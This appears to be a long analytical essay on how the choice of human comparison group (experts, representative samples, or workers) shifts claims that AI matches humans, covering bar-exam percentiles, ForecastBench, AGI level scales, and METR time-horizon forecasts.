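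The calculation assumes that both groups have the same spread. If the weaker group's scores were 25% more spread out, a system at the stronger group's average would be at the 74th percentile of the weaker group instead of the 79th. The World Bank article reports the gap in SDs of all four countries' students combined. That SD includes the differences between countries, so the SD within a country is probably about 5% smaller. Correcting for this would raise the range from the 78th–81st percentile to roughly the 79th–82nd.

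The calculation also assumes that both groups find the same questions hard. Suppose one group leads by 16 points on software engineering and is level on theory. It would lead by eight points on an exam split equally between the two subjects, and would have no lead on an exam about theory alone. No single value of d would then describe the two groups, because the effect of choosing one panel over the other would depend on the mix of questions.

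### GPT-4 on the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test American law graduates take to qualify, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. It did not explain how it had worked out the percentile. Estimates for the same answers vary widely with the people in the comparison:

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Essays only |
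|---|---|---|
| People who took the February exam in Illinois | about 90th percentile | 69th |
| People who took the July exam in Illinois | 68th | 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th–48th | 15th |

Most people who take the exam in February have already failed the July exam, so the first row compares GPT-4 with an unusually weak group. The last two rows are rougher estimates because they assume scores follow the normal curve. Still, nearly all licensed lawyers have passed the exam, so the last row is the right one for a claim about lawyers. It puts GPT-4 slightly below the middle on the whole exam and well below most lawyers on the essays.

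### Two panels on the same forecasting questions

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, scores probability forecasts of future events. It has one panel from the general public and another of "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Its measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

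In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters, where lower is better. But many models beat the public's median forecast, which had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. Whether AI had passed humans at forecasting therefore depended on which of the two groups it was compared with.

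The method of combining a panel's forecasts also changes the baseline. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, gives the superforecasters' median forecast a score of 0.111 on one set of questions and the public's 0.145, where lower is better. Using the public's mean forecast instead worsens its score to 0.159, a change about 40% as large as the gap between the two panels' median scores.

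Comparisons with the two panels no longer give such different results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably caught up with the stronger panel. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters' results all come from 2024, so the institute must compare them statistically with systems that answered later questions. The objection is reasonable, though Good Judgment is a superforecasting company with an obvious interest in the result.

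A newer contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem because professional forecasters and AI systems took part in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead so small that it could easily be chance. The bot team therefore roughly matched the professional team, but four of the professionals each beat every individual bot.

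### When every panel gives the same verdict

The choice of panel stops mattering once a system scores well above every plausible panel, as leading models now do on GPQA Diamond. A system 3 SD above the stronger group's average is at the 99.9th percentile of that group, so comparing it with a group 0.8 SD weaker can add only about 0.1 percentile points.

Evaluators can check whether they need a more representative panel by comparing the system with the weakest and strongest panels they consider plausible. If it beats both, a more representative panel would cost money without changing the verdict. If it beats only the weaker one, they should report both comparisons. A perfect score doesn't show how far the system is ahead, and its lead may not carry over to harder questions.

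### The case for the best specialists

Evaluators have to decide whom to compare the system with. They could choose the best available specialists, a representative sample of people, or the people whose work the system would replace or assist.

Specialists make the most sense as a baseline when a model could do serious harm. Someone planning a biological attack who can't recruit a virologist might ask a model instead, so a company deciding on safeguards needs to know whether the model's advice is as good as a virologist's. Ordinary adults would be a useless baseline because most would score close to zero, so even a poor model would beat them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* says expert performance will often be the most informative baseline for chemical and biological evaluations, partly because people often treat expert level as the threshold for high competence. Expert performance is also a steadier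 comparison than the latest models' scores.

Specialists are also the right baseline for deciding whether to give an AI system an unsolved research problem, because the average scientist's score matters little if the best person in the field is available.

Evaluators can usually recruit only a few specialists, so chance has a large effect on a specialist baseline. A model that falls short of specialists also isn't necessarily safe. If a virologist would get 60% of the questions right, a model that gets 45% could still be a great help to someone who would get 5%.

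### The case for a representative sample

A representative sample of people shows whether a system has the abilities that people in general have. A specialist panel could miss basic weaknesses, such as the trouble leading models had reading analogue clocks in early 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes wide sampling as critical to understanding the full range of human capabilities.

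A general-population baseline also makes results easier to compare across subjects. "Better than 90% of adults" refers to the same people in arithmetic and in music, while the standard for an expert varies by field. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that readers can make sense of relative forecasting scores only if the comparison includes groups whose abilities they already understand, such as the average member of the public.

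The average-adult baseline suits claims about general intelligence and decisions about assistants that millions of people will use for everyday tasks, but it is a poor guide to specialised work. If only one adult in 1,000 can solve a problem, a model that solves it one time in 20 is far ahead of the average adult and still too unreliable to use.

### The case for the people doing the work

An employer or hospital deciding whether to buy a system needs to know what would happen without it. The relevant comparison is with its own staff using their usual tools, whether or not they are the best in the profession.

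*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car. Many drivers now have safety technology such as automatic braking, so comparing the car with a person driving without it would not be very informative. Suppose that, over the same distance, unaided drivers have ten crashes, drivers with safety technology have six and the self-driving car has eight. A regulator who used unaided drivers as the baseline would approve the car, even though it has a third more crashes than drivers with the technology.

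This baseline is the most useful for a decision about a particular workplace, but the result is hard to apply elsewhere and goes out of date as staff and tools change.

Many published baselines fit none of these three choices well. A panel of a few dozen degree holders who answered an invitation is usually better than a representative sample and worse than the best specialists, and often no one is considering replacing its members with AI. Evaluators who use such a panel should say which of the three groups they would have preferred.

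### Percentiles of skilled adults

In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, he was referring to GPT-6 Astra, and the AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Several groups have proposed scales that could settle such arguments by comparing AI with humans, but they disagree about which humans to use. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, scores systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means matching the versatility and proficiency of a "well-educated adult".

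Morris and colleagues use percentiles of "skilled adults", meaning people who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, that would be adults who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Required performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
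| Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A system can reach a performance level narrowly, on one task, or generally, on most cognitive tasks. AlphaFold counts as narrow superhuman AI because it predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists.

"Expert" is a higher standard here than in most company announcements. If "skilled adults" in chemistry means chemists with doctorates, a model that matches the median one is only Competent. But the term could also include everyone who remembers some chemistry from school. Suppose 1,000 people know some chemistry, and the 100 with doctorates are better at it than all the rest. The median chemist with a doctorate is then at the 95th percentile, so the same model would be an Expert.

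A gap of 0.8 SD between two possible reference populations can also change a system's level. A system at the 90th percentile of the weaker population rates as Expert, but it is only at the 68th percentile of the stronger one, where it rates as Competent.

Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. By their own definition, they should have compared it with people who can draw, and beating nine in ten illustrators would be a much stronger claim. They also do not propose a benchmark, so anyone placing a system on their scale must first choose the tasks and the people to compare it with.

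### Google DeepMind's ten abilities

Burnell and colleagues propose a more specific baseline group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly an American high school diploma). They set this minimum because real-world tasks require knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and improve through formal education.

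The sample would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools. The tasks would cover ten abilities, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition, and would be private so that systems could not have seen the answers. The resulting profile would show the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each ability. The profiles in the paper are for hypothetical systems.

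A system above the median on all ten abilities, which Burnell and colleagues say can match at least half of the sample, meets a much higher standard than the average person does. If the ten abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be larger, but still well below half.

The educational minimum also doesn't specify which country the sample should come from. Judging by the OECD's literacy results, a Finnish sample would set a much higher standard for reading than a Chilean one, even if each were representative of its country.

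Sample size limits comparisons at the top of the scale. In a sample of 1,000 people, only about ten are above the 99th percentile. If one adult in 100,000 has a rare skill, a random sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of including nobody who has it. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability, and say that a system at the 99th percentile on everything would need further scrutiny. They also want systems tested separately in the workflows where they will be used. The natural baseline for those tests is the people who currently do the work.

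### A scale for the whole world

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, use the whole world's population. They define the difficulty of a question as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly and B is the base of the logarithm. If B is 10 and one person in 1,000 would succeed, p is 0.001 and L is 3. If one person in 10,000 would succeed, L is 4. The scale keeps high levels of skill apart, whereas the 99.9th and 99.99th percentiles look almost the same.

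Romero and colleagues are inconsistent about the formula. When they calibrate the scale, they use −log₁₀(p/√10), which puts the one-in-1,000 question at 3.5. The extra half level is the same for every question, so it doesn't change the bases they estimate, but it could mislead anyone comparing levels.

Nobody has tested a random sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues start from five sets of existing results:

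| Source | People tested | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 in reading, mathematics and science |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | Children aged about 9–10 and 13–14 | 300 in mathematics and science |
| ICAR | Mostly young adults and students, many of them American | 25 reasoning questions |
| UK Biobank | British adults aged 40–69 | 13 reasoning questions in two minutes |
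| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the United States and Britain | 401, from simple sums to advanced science |

A language model then estimates what share of the world's population would answer the question correctly. Its prompt includes the question and answer, a description of the people tested, the percentage who got it right, and an instruction to allow for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and health. For example, 19% of the PISA students correctly worked out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, which puts the question at 0.72 for those students on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If the model estimated that 5% of the world would succeed, the question would move to 1.30.

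### How accurate are the estimates?

To test the method, Romero and colleagues gave five language models the results of a subgroup, such as one country or the younger participants, and asked them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. They also report how far off the subgroup's own results would be if nobody adjusted them:

| Test | Average error of the five models | Average error without adjustment |
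|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0–4.3 points | 6.8 points |
| PISA | 8.7–11.2 points | – |
| TIMSS | 12.1–16.4 points | 12.9 points |

The models clearly helped on ICAR. On TIMSS, two did slightly better than no adjustment and three did worse. The models were also worse at ranking the TIMSS questions by difficulty, with predictions that had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.71 with the true results, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted ones. The two sets of TIMSS figures may not cover exactly the same countries and questions, but there is little sign that the language models added anything there.

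The correlation also varied widely between countries around this average. It was about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, and 0.02 in another that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues therefore argue that the method fails predictably as cultural distance grows, rather than at random. Most of the world's people live outside the countries where it works best.

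*Population Fidelity* (2026) found a similar weakness in language models' predictions of survey answers on subjects such as religious attendance and political ideology. A simple baseline that predicted the survey's central result for every group was more accurate than the median language model on every question. Predicting opinions differs from predicting exam results, but both require the model to predict how groups of people differ.

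Estimating results for the whole world is harder than any of these tests. In the validation, the model had to predict results for a population that included the subgroup, and everyone in that population had taken the exam. The world also includes people who never attended school and babies, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that including babies makes "human level" easier for AI to reach. Nobody knows the true results for the world, but the models' estimates disagree, so they can't all be right. On the UK Biobank questions, DeepSeek-V3.1's estimates for the world differed from the British results by 18 points on average, and Grok 3's by 41 points.

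### Why the scale is weakest for experts

An error of a few percentage points in the estimated share of people who can answer a question matters little when the question is easy. If half the world can answer it, a three-point error moves L by less than 0.03. But if only 0.1% can, an estimate that is three points too high gives 3.1%, and L falls from 3 to 1.5. The method could therefore be as accurate as it was on ICAR and still be useless for questions that only specialists can answer.

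Direct testing would be very expensive. Estimating p, the share of people who can answer a question, to within about 10% of its value takes roughly 100 correct answers. That means testing 100,000 people if one in 1,000 can answer the question, and ten million if one in 100,000 can. The data come mostly from tests of school subjects and general reasoning, so they provide little evidence about the skills of a virologist or a research mathematician.

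The estimated bases add more uncertainty. Romero and colleagues use a language model to rate each question from 0 to 5 on 18 abilities and types of knowledge, following a published set of criteria called ADeLe. The original criteria assume a base of 10, meaning that a tenth as many people reach each level as reach the one below. For each ability, Romero and colleagues fit a line through the average difficulty at each rated level, and the slope gives a new base. The new bases range from about 1.3 for spatial reasoning to 32 for volume, which reflects how long a task takes. For knowledge, the new base is 5.1, so an AI system rated at level 5 would have matched about one person in 3,400 instead of one in 100,000.

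Romero and colleagues compare choosing a reference to choosing the length of the metre, which could have been different without making measurement less useful. This is a fair defence of using the world's population as the unit, but it doesn't help if nobody can measure p accurately.

At the top of the scale, p also measures how many people have learned something, which may have little to do with how hard it is. If only the 80,000 residents of a town know the name of its main square, about one person in 100,000 worldwide can name it. In base 10, naming the square is a level 5 task, the same as a research problem that one person in 100,000 can solve.

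It may be easier to estimate the two parts of p separately: the share of people trained in a specialism and the share of those specialists who can solve the problem. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the training, 30% of a specialist panel solve the problem, and nobody outside the specialism can. Then p is 0.00003 and L is 4.5 in base 10. If 60% of a stronger panel solved it, L would fall only to 4.2. Doubling the experts' score lowers L by less than a third of a level, so a mediocre panel would distort L less than it distorts a claim that a model beats the average expert.

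## How the choice of baseline moves forecasts

Forecasts of when AI will reach expert level usually extend a trend, and the human baseline sets the scale for measuring it. If the baseline is too weak by the same proportion on every task, the forecast date is too early by a calculable amount. If the baseline is weaker for hard tasks than for easy ones, the estimated speed of progress is wrong too.

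METR's time horizon is the best example, because it expresses AI progress directly in human working time and because many forecasters rely on it.

### From timed attempts to a trend

METR first calculates each task's length as the geometric mean of its contractors' times on successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five.

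Kwa and colleagues ran each AI agent about eight times on each of some 170 tasks, which took people between one second and 30 hours. They then used a logistic curve to find each agent's 50% horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. According to METR, on tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

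The last step is to plot the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line. The models range from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds in 2019, to o3, with 110 minutes in 2025. In Kwa and colleagues' best fit, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

They extended the trend line to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, partly because new employees start to become useful after about a month. Their central estimate for reaching that length was mid-2029. If the faster pace of 2024 and early 2025 continued, 2027 would be more likely.

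### The pace since 2024

The faster pace continued. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated separate doubling times for 2024 and for 2025 up to August. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeated a figure from the news site The Information for the latest models.

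| Period | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2024 | about 185 days | ryan_greenblatt |
| 2025, up to August | about 135 days | ryan_greenblatt |
| Pace as of early 2026 | about 110 days | *METR Time Horizons* |
| Late 2026 | about 110 days | Faisal |

By 2026 the models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. None of the tasks took people more than 30 hours, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. According to Faisal, models such as GPT-6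 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

### How much later the date is with faster experts

METR's contractors were new to the projects they worked on, and the best engineers would be faster. If the experts a forecaster cares about are k times as fast as the contractors on every task, a task that took the contractors t hours takes these experts t/k hours. An agent's horizon then falls from h to h/k, although the agent solves the same tasks.

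If the horizon is h₀ today and doubles every T months, then after m months it is

h = h₀ × 2^(m/T)

and it reaches a threshold H after T × log₂(H/h₀) months. Replacing h₀ with h₀/k gives

T × log₂(kH/h₀) = T × log₂(H/h₀) + T × log₂(k)

The faster experts therefore delay the date by log₂(k) doublings:

| Experts' speed compared with contractors | Doublings | Delay if T is 7 months | Delay if T is 4 months |
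|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 0.3 | 2 months | 1 month |
| 2 times | 1.0 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 5 times | 2.3 | 16 months | 9 months |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 23 months | 13 months |
| 18 times | 4.2 | 29 months | 17 months |

The rows for 5 and 18 match the range METR found when it compared its own maintainers with contractors.

The same disagreement about the baseline shifts a forecast less when progress is faster. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours and horizons double every 3.6 months, a model should reach 167 hours about seven months after Astra, in the first half of 2027. If the baseline were instead set by timing experts who work ten times as fast, the forecast would move to the first half of 2028.

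Other assumptions can matter far more than the baseline. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR, gives an example from the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Changing only how quickly growth in the horizon speeds up can move the model's forecast for the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

The delay applies to a threshold defined in experts' time, such as "a month of expert work". Whom METR timed doesn't affect the date when an agent will be able to complete a particular project. Someone forecasting that date can therefore estimate how long METR's contractors would need for the project and look up when the trend reaches that length.

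### Errors that change the slope

On a logarithmic scale, dividing every horizon by k lowers the line by log k without changing its slope. That is why Kwa and colleagues could write that even if the measurements were off by a factor of ten, agents would still be doing days or weeks of human work within a decade.

The slope changes if the error depends on the length of the task. Suppose experts are no faster than contractors on one-minute tasks and ten times as fast on 1,000-minute tasks, with the advantage growing as the cube root of task length. A task that takes a contractor t minutes then takes an expert t^(2/3) minutes. Measured in expert time, the logarithm of an agent's horizon grows two-thirds as fast, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 10.5 months.

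On the seven-month trend, an agent with a horizon of 1,000 minutes in contractors' time is 23 months away from a one-month horizon. The wait rises to 47 months if experts are always ten times as fast as contractors, and to 70 months if that error grows with task length. The 70-month figure is extreme because it assumes that experts would be a hundred times as fast as contractors on tasks that take experts a month. If their advantage stopped growing at tenfold, the wait would be 47 months.

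METR's author argues that errors related to task length would not affect the doubling time much, because the tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000. This is right for modest errors. If the error grows by a factor of two over that whole range, a doubling time of seven months becomes 7.6 months.

Over a shorter range, the same error matters much more. METR's author credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no timed attempts, so errors in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Suppose METR's estimates are right for one-hour tasks but double the true length for five-hour tasks. If the measured horizon rose from one hour to five in a little over nine months, it would appear to double every four months. The true horizon would have risen from one hour to only two and a half, which is a seven-month doubling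 time and no acceleration.

The growth since then is harder to explain away. If the true doubling time had stayed at seven months while the measured one was 3.6 months, METR's lengths for week-long tasks would have to be about six times too long compared with its lengths for one-hour tasks. An error that large is possible, given how much faster METR's maintainers were.

### Witkin's case against the graph

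In *Against the METR graph*, published by the AI news site Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's errors grow with task length because its baseliners often worked outside their speciality. Specialists might finish the long tasks much sooner than the baseliners did, but even they can't beat the minimum time that a very short task takes. The true range of task lengths would then be narrower than METR's, and progress would be slower than METR estimates.

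This is plausible, but METR's data better support the opposite view. Kwa and colleagues found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin cites this as evidence that the times are inflated, and they probably are. But the inflation is proportionally largest on short tasks, so removing it would widen the range of task lengths and make progress look faster.

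Leaving out failed attempts has a similar effect. People failed more often on long tasks, so METR's lengths for those tasks are more likely to be too short. In an extreme case, counting only successful attempts would make proving Fermat's Last Theorem a task of about seven years, the time Andrew Wiles took, although mathematicians had been failing at it for more than three centuries.

Kwa and colleagues also publish times for two of the issues from METR's own code. A maintainer fixed one in 5 minutes and a contractor took 81, about 16 times as long. On the other, the maintainer took 20 minutes and the contractor took 113, less than six times as long, for a solution that still needed changes. Two tasks prove very little, but on these the maintainers had a smaller advantage on the longer one, contrary to Witkin's argument.

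A separate benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, comes with estimates of how long each task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, though nobody timed engineers doing the tasks. Measured against this baseline, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues think the estimates for the easiest tasks are lower than the time contractors would need.

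Witkin also objects to how METR found and paid its baseliners. It recruited 140 engineers, mostly through its employees' professional contacts, and paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. He thinks hourly pay encouraged most of them to work slowly, because only the fastest person on each task won the speed bonus.

That bonus was the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task. On a task averaging four hours, someone on $80 an hour would earn another $80 by taking an extra hour, but would risk losing the $320 bonus. If the delay cut their chance of being fastest by more than 25 percentage points, they would lose money on average. They could also have spent that hour on another paid task. The incentive to work slowly seems weak, except for people who had no chance of being fastest or had run out of other tasks.

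METR's sample limits what it can say about "humans" in general. Engineers with degrees from leading universities are probably faster than most, so a more representative sample might well have taken longer on the tasks, which would have given the models longer time horizons.

### What happens when the human times are uncertain

METR calculated its published confidence intervals as if the human time for each task were known exactly. Witkin expected the intervals for those times to be "enormous". *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the results with the uncertainty in human times included, and the intervals for models' horizons became only 14% wider, because random errors across many tasks mostly cancel out.

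Systematic errors don't cancel out. When ErnestScribbler assumed an error as large as the typical difference between two people, horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months if the doubling time T is four months. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, which would mean reaching a threshold about two months earlier. METR's author estimates that using arithmetic means would make task lengths about 25% longer, a shift of just over one month.

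The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. METR (2026) also reports that the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days when it switched to a larger set of tasks, though it kept the old estimates for the earliest models.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners. If it did, the long tasks would take an average baseliner longer than METR's figures, and progress measured against an average baseliner would be faster. METR could make this testable by publishing which baseliner attempted each task, with the names removed.

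The curve may also be the wrong shape. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. The increase in difficulty from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much smaller than the increase from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases in time. The time people spend reading instructions may be part of the reason, since it makes easy tasks take longer without making them harder for AI.

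This makes the models' rapid progress through that range less impressive than it looked. It matters less for forecasts that start from today's horizons, because the relationship is close to a straight line beyond 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

### Comparing models with human reliability

A 50% success rate is an arbitrary standard, and people don't always meet it either. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the human baseliners by the same method as for the models, it was only about an hour and a half. By that measure, o3 had already passed the baseliners in April 2025.

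The researchers think abandoned attempts make the human figure artificially low. They paid people for up to eight hours per task, so they would have expected a horizon of about eight hours. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings. Whether abandoned attempts count therefore moves the date on which models "pass the baseliners" by 17 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or by ten months if it doubles every four.

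Another approach replaces the fixed 50% success threshold with the human baseliners' success rate, so the horizon is the task length beyond which the model succeeds less often than they do. GPT-5 was more reliable than METR's baseliners on tasks of up to about four and a half hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon. On data up to late 2025, this human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months.

But the human-relative horizon is extremely sensitive to the baseline. It depends on where the model's success curve crosses the human one, and if the two are nearly parallel, a slight tilt in either moves the crossing point far. Claude Opus 4.5's curve was almost parallel to the human one, which gave it a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The fitted human success rate on 16-hour tasks was 22%. If better-motivated people would have succeeded 50% of the time, Opus 4.5's horizon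 drops to 36 minutes.

Comparing models with real human success rates is fairer than expecting a reliability that people don't achieve. But the fast growth measured against METR's baseliners can't support a forecast, because it depends so much on how often those people gave up. The data do suggest that Opus 4.5 was at least as reliable as the people METR hired, working under METR's conditions.

### Horizons on real work

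Some of the largest gaps appear when the comparison moves from benchmark tasks to people's jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI's and Google's figures on how well their models do real work inside the companies. It compares these with METR-style horizons estimated from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

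A constant ratio would delay reaching any threshold by just over five doublings, or about 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam reports that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, forecasts for real work need a slower trend as well as a later starting point.

The choice of curve can't account for a gap this large. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves could double recent models' 80% horizons or cut their 50% horizons by up to 35%. But the two kinds of horizon being compared cover different tasks as well as different people. Real work has vaguer goals and depends more on knowing the company, and employees may give better models harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. Four months is also a short time for estimating a trend.

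METR's November update gives similar evidence for work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human working time is a poor measure for such tasks, since a person who spends twice as long on a philosophical argument doesn't necessarily judge it better.

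### Passing the average expert or the best one

The date when AI is forecast to "pass human experts" depends on whether the baseline is the average expert or the fastest one. If the factor of 2.3 in ErnestScribbler's analysis is one standard deviation of working speed, the fastest of 12 engineers would typically be about four times as fast as the average one, and the fastest of 1,000 about 15 times as fast. With horizons doubling every four months, models would match the fastest of 12 about eight months after they match the average engineer, and the fastest of 1,000 about 16 months after. These delays are probably overestimates, because some of the difference between people's times is luck.

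Scores on other benchmarks show similar delays. On GPQA Diamond, o3 passed the 81% baseline about three months after o1 passed OpenAI's panel. On ForecastBench, the report that models had likely matched superforecasters came nine months after the report that many models had passed the public.

When progress is slower, AI can take far longer to go from beating some human players to beating the best. The chess program Mac Hack beat a human opponent in a tournament in 1967, but Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match until 1997. A forecast made in 1960 that computers would "beat humans at chess" within ten years would have been right if "humans" meant players like Mac Hack's opponent, but 27 years too early if it meant the world champion.

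Forecasters of AI research often use the stricter meaning. The scenario AI 2027 compares its "superhuman coder" with the best engineer at a leading AI company, and also requires it to be much faster and cheaper. Kwa and colleagues at METR borrowed their one-month (167-hour) threshold from the researcher Richard Ngo, whose "one-month AGI" has to outperform most people knowledgeable about a task when they are given a month to do it. An AI system that succeeded half the time on month-long software tasks would meet METR's threshold, but it would miss Ngo's if most engineers succeeded more often.

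### A forecast for the end of 2026

In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, and by early March Cotra, who had joined METR, thought her forecast was much too conservative.

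The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. The true horizon could therefore have been well below her 20th percentile or far above her 80th, and nobody could have been certain whether a model had already reached 24 hours. METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours applied to nearly the whole range she expected.

GPT-6 Astra's horizon on the new tasks is about a working week, close to her 80th percentile. The resolution of a formal forecasting question would have depended on which set of tasks counted. The old set has nothing longer than 30 hours, so it can't show directly whether a model succeeds at half of all 40-hour tasks. The new set can, but the lengths of its longest tasks rely on METR's estimates of how long people would take. The question would have needed a rule for what to do if the measure changed, which someone writing it in January could easily have left out.

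### Survey questions and forecasting questions

Surveys of experts are even more sensitive to definitions, because each respondent has to imagine the baseline. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

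The two dates are 69 years apart, although an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The wording seems to have made people picture different things, perhaps a list of skills when asked about tasks and the disappearance of surgeons and teachers when asked about occupations. In both questions, "human workers" could mean average workers or the best ones. A respondent thinking of the best surgeon would reasonably give a later date than one thinking of a typical surgeon, even if they agreed about the pace of AI progress.

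Sites that run forecasting questions try to avoid this by listing exact conditions, but those conditions can cause other problems. A long-running question on Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive. Among other things, the system must score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The reference population is clear, but the system must also have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, and a model trained on much of the public internet has almost certainly seen more than that. Read literally, the training-data condition could exclude a system even if it gets every answer right.
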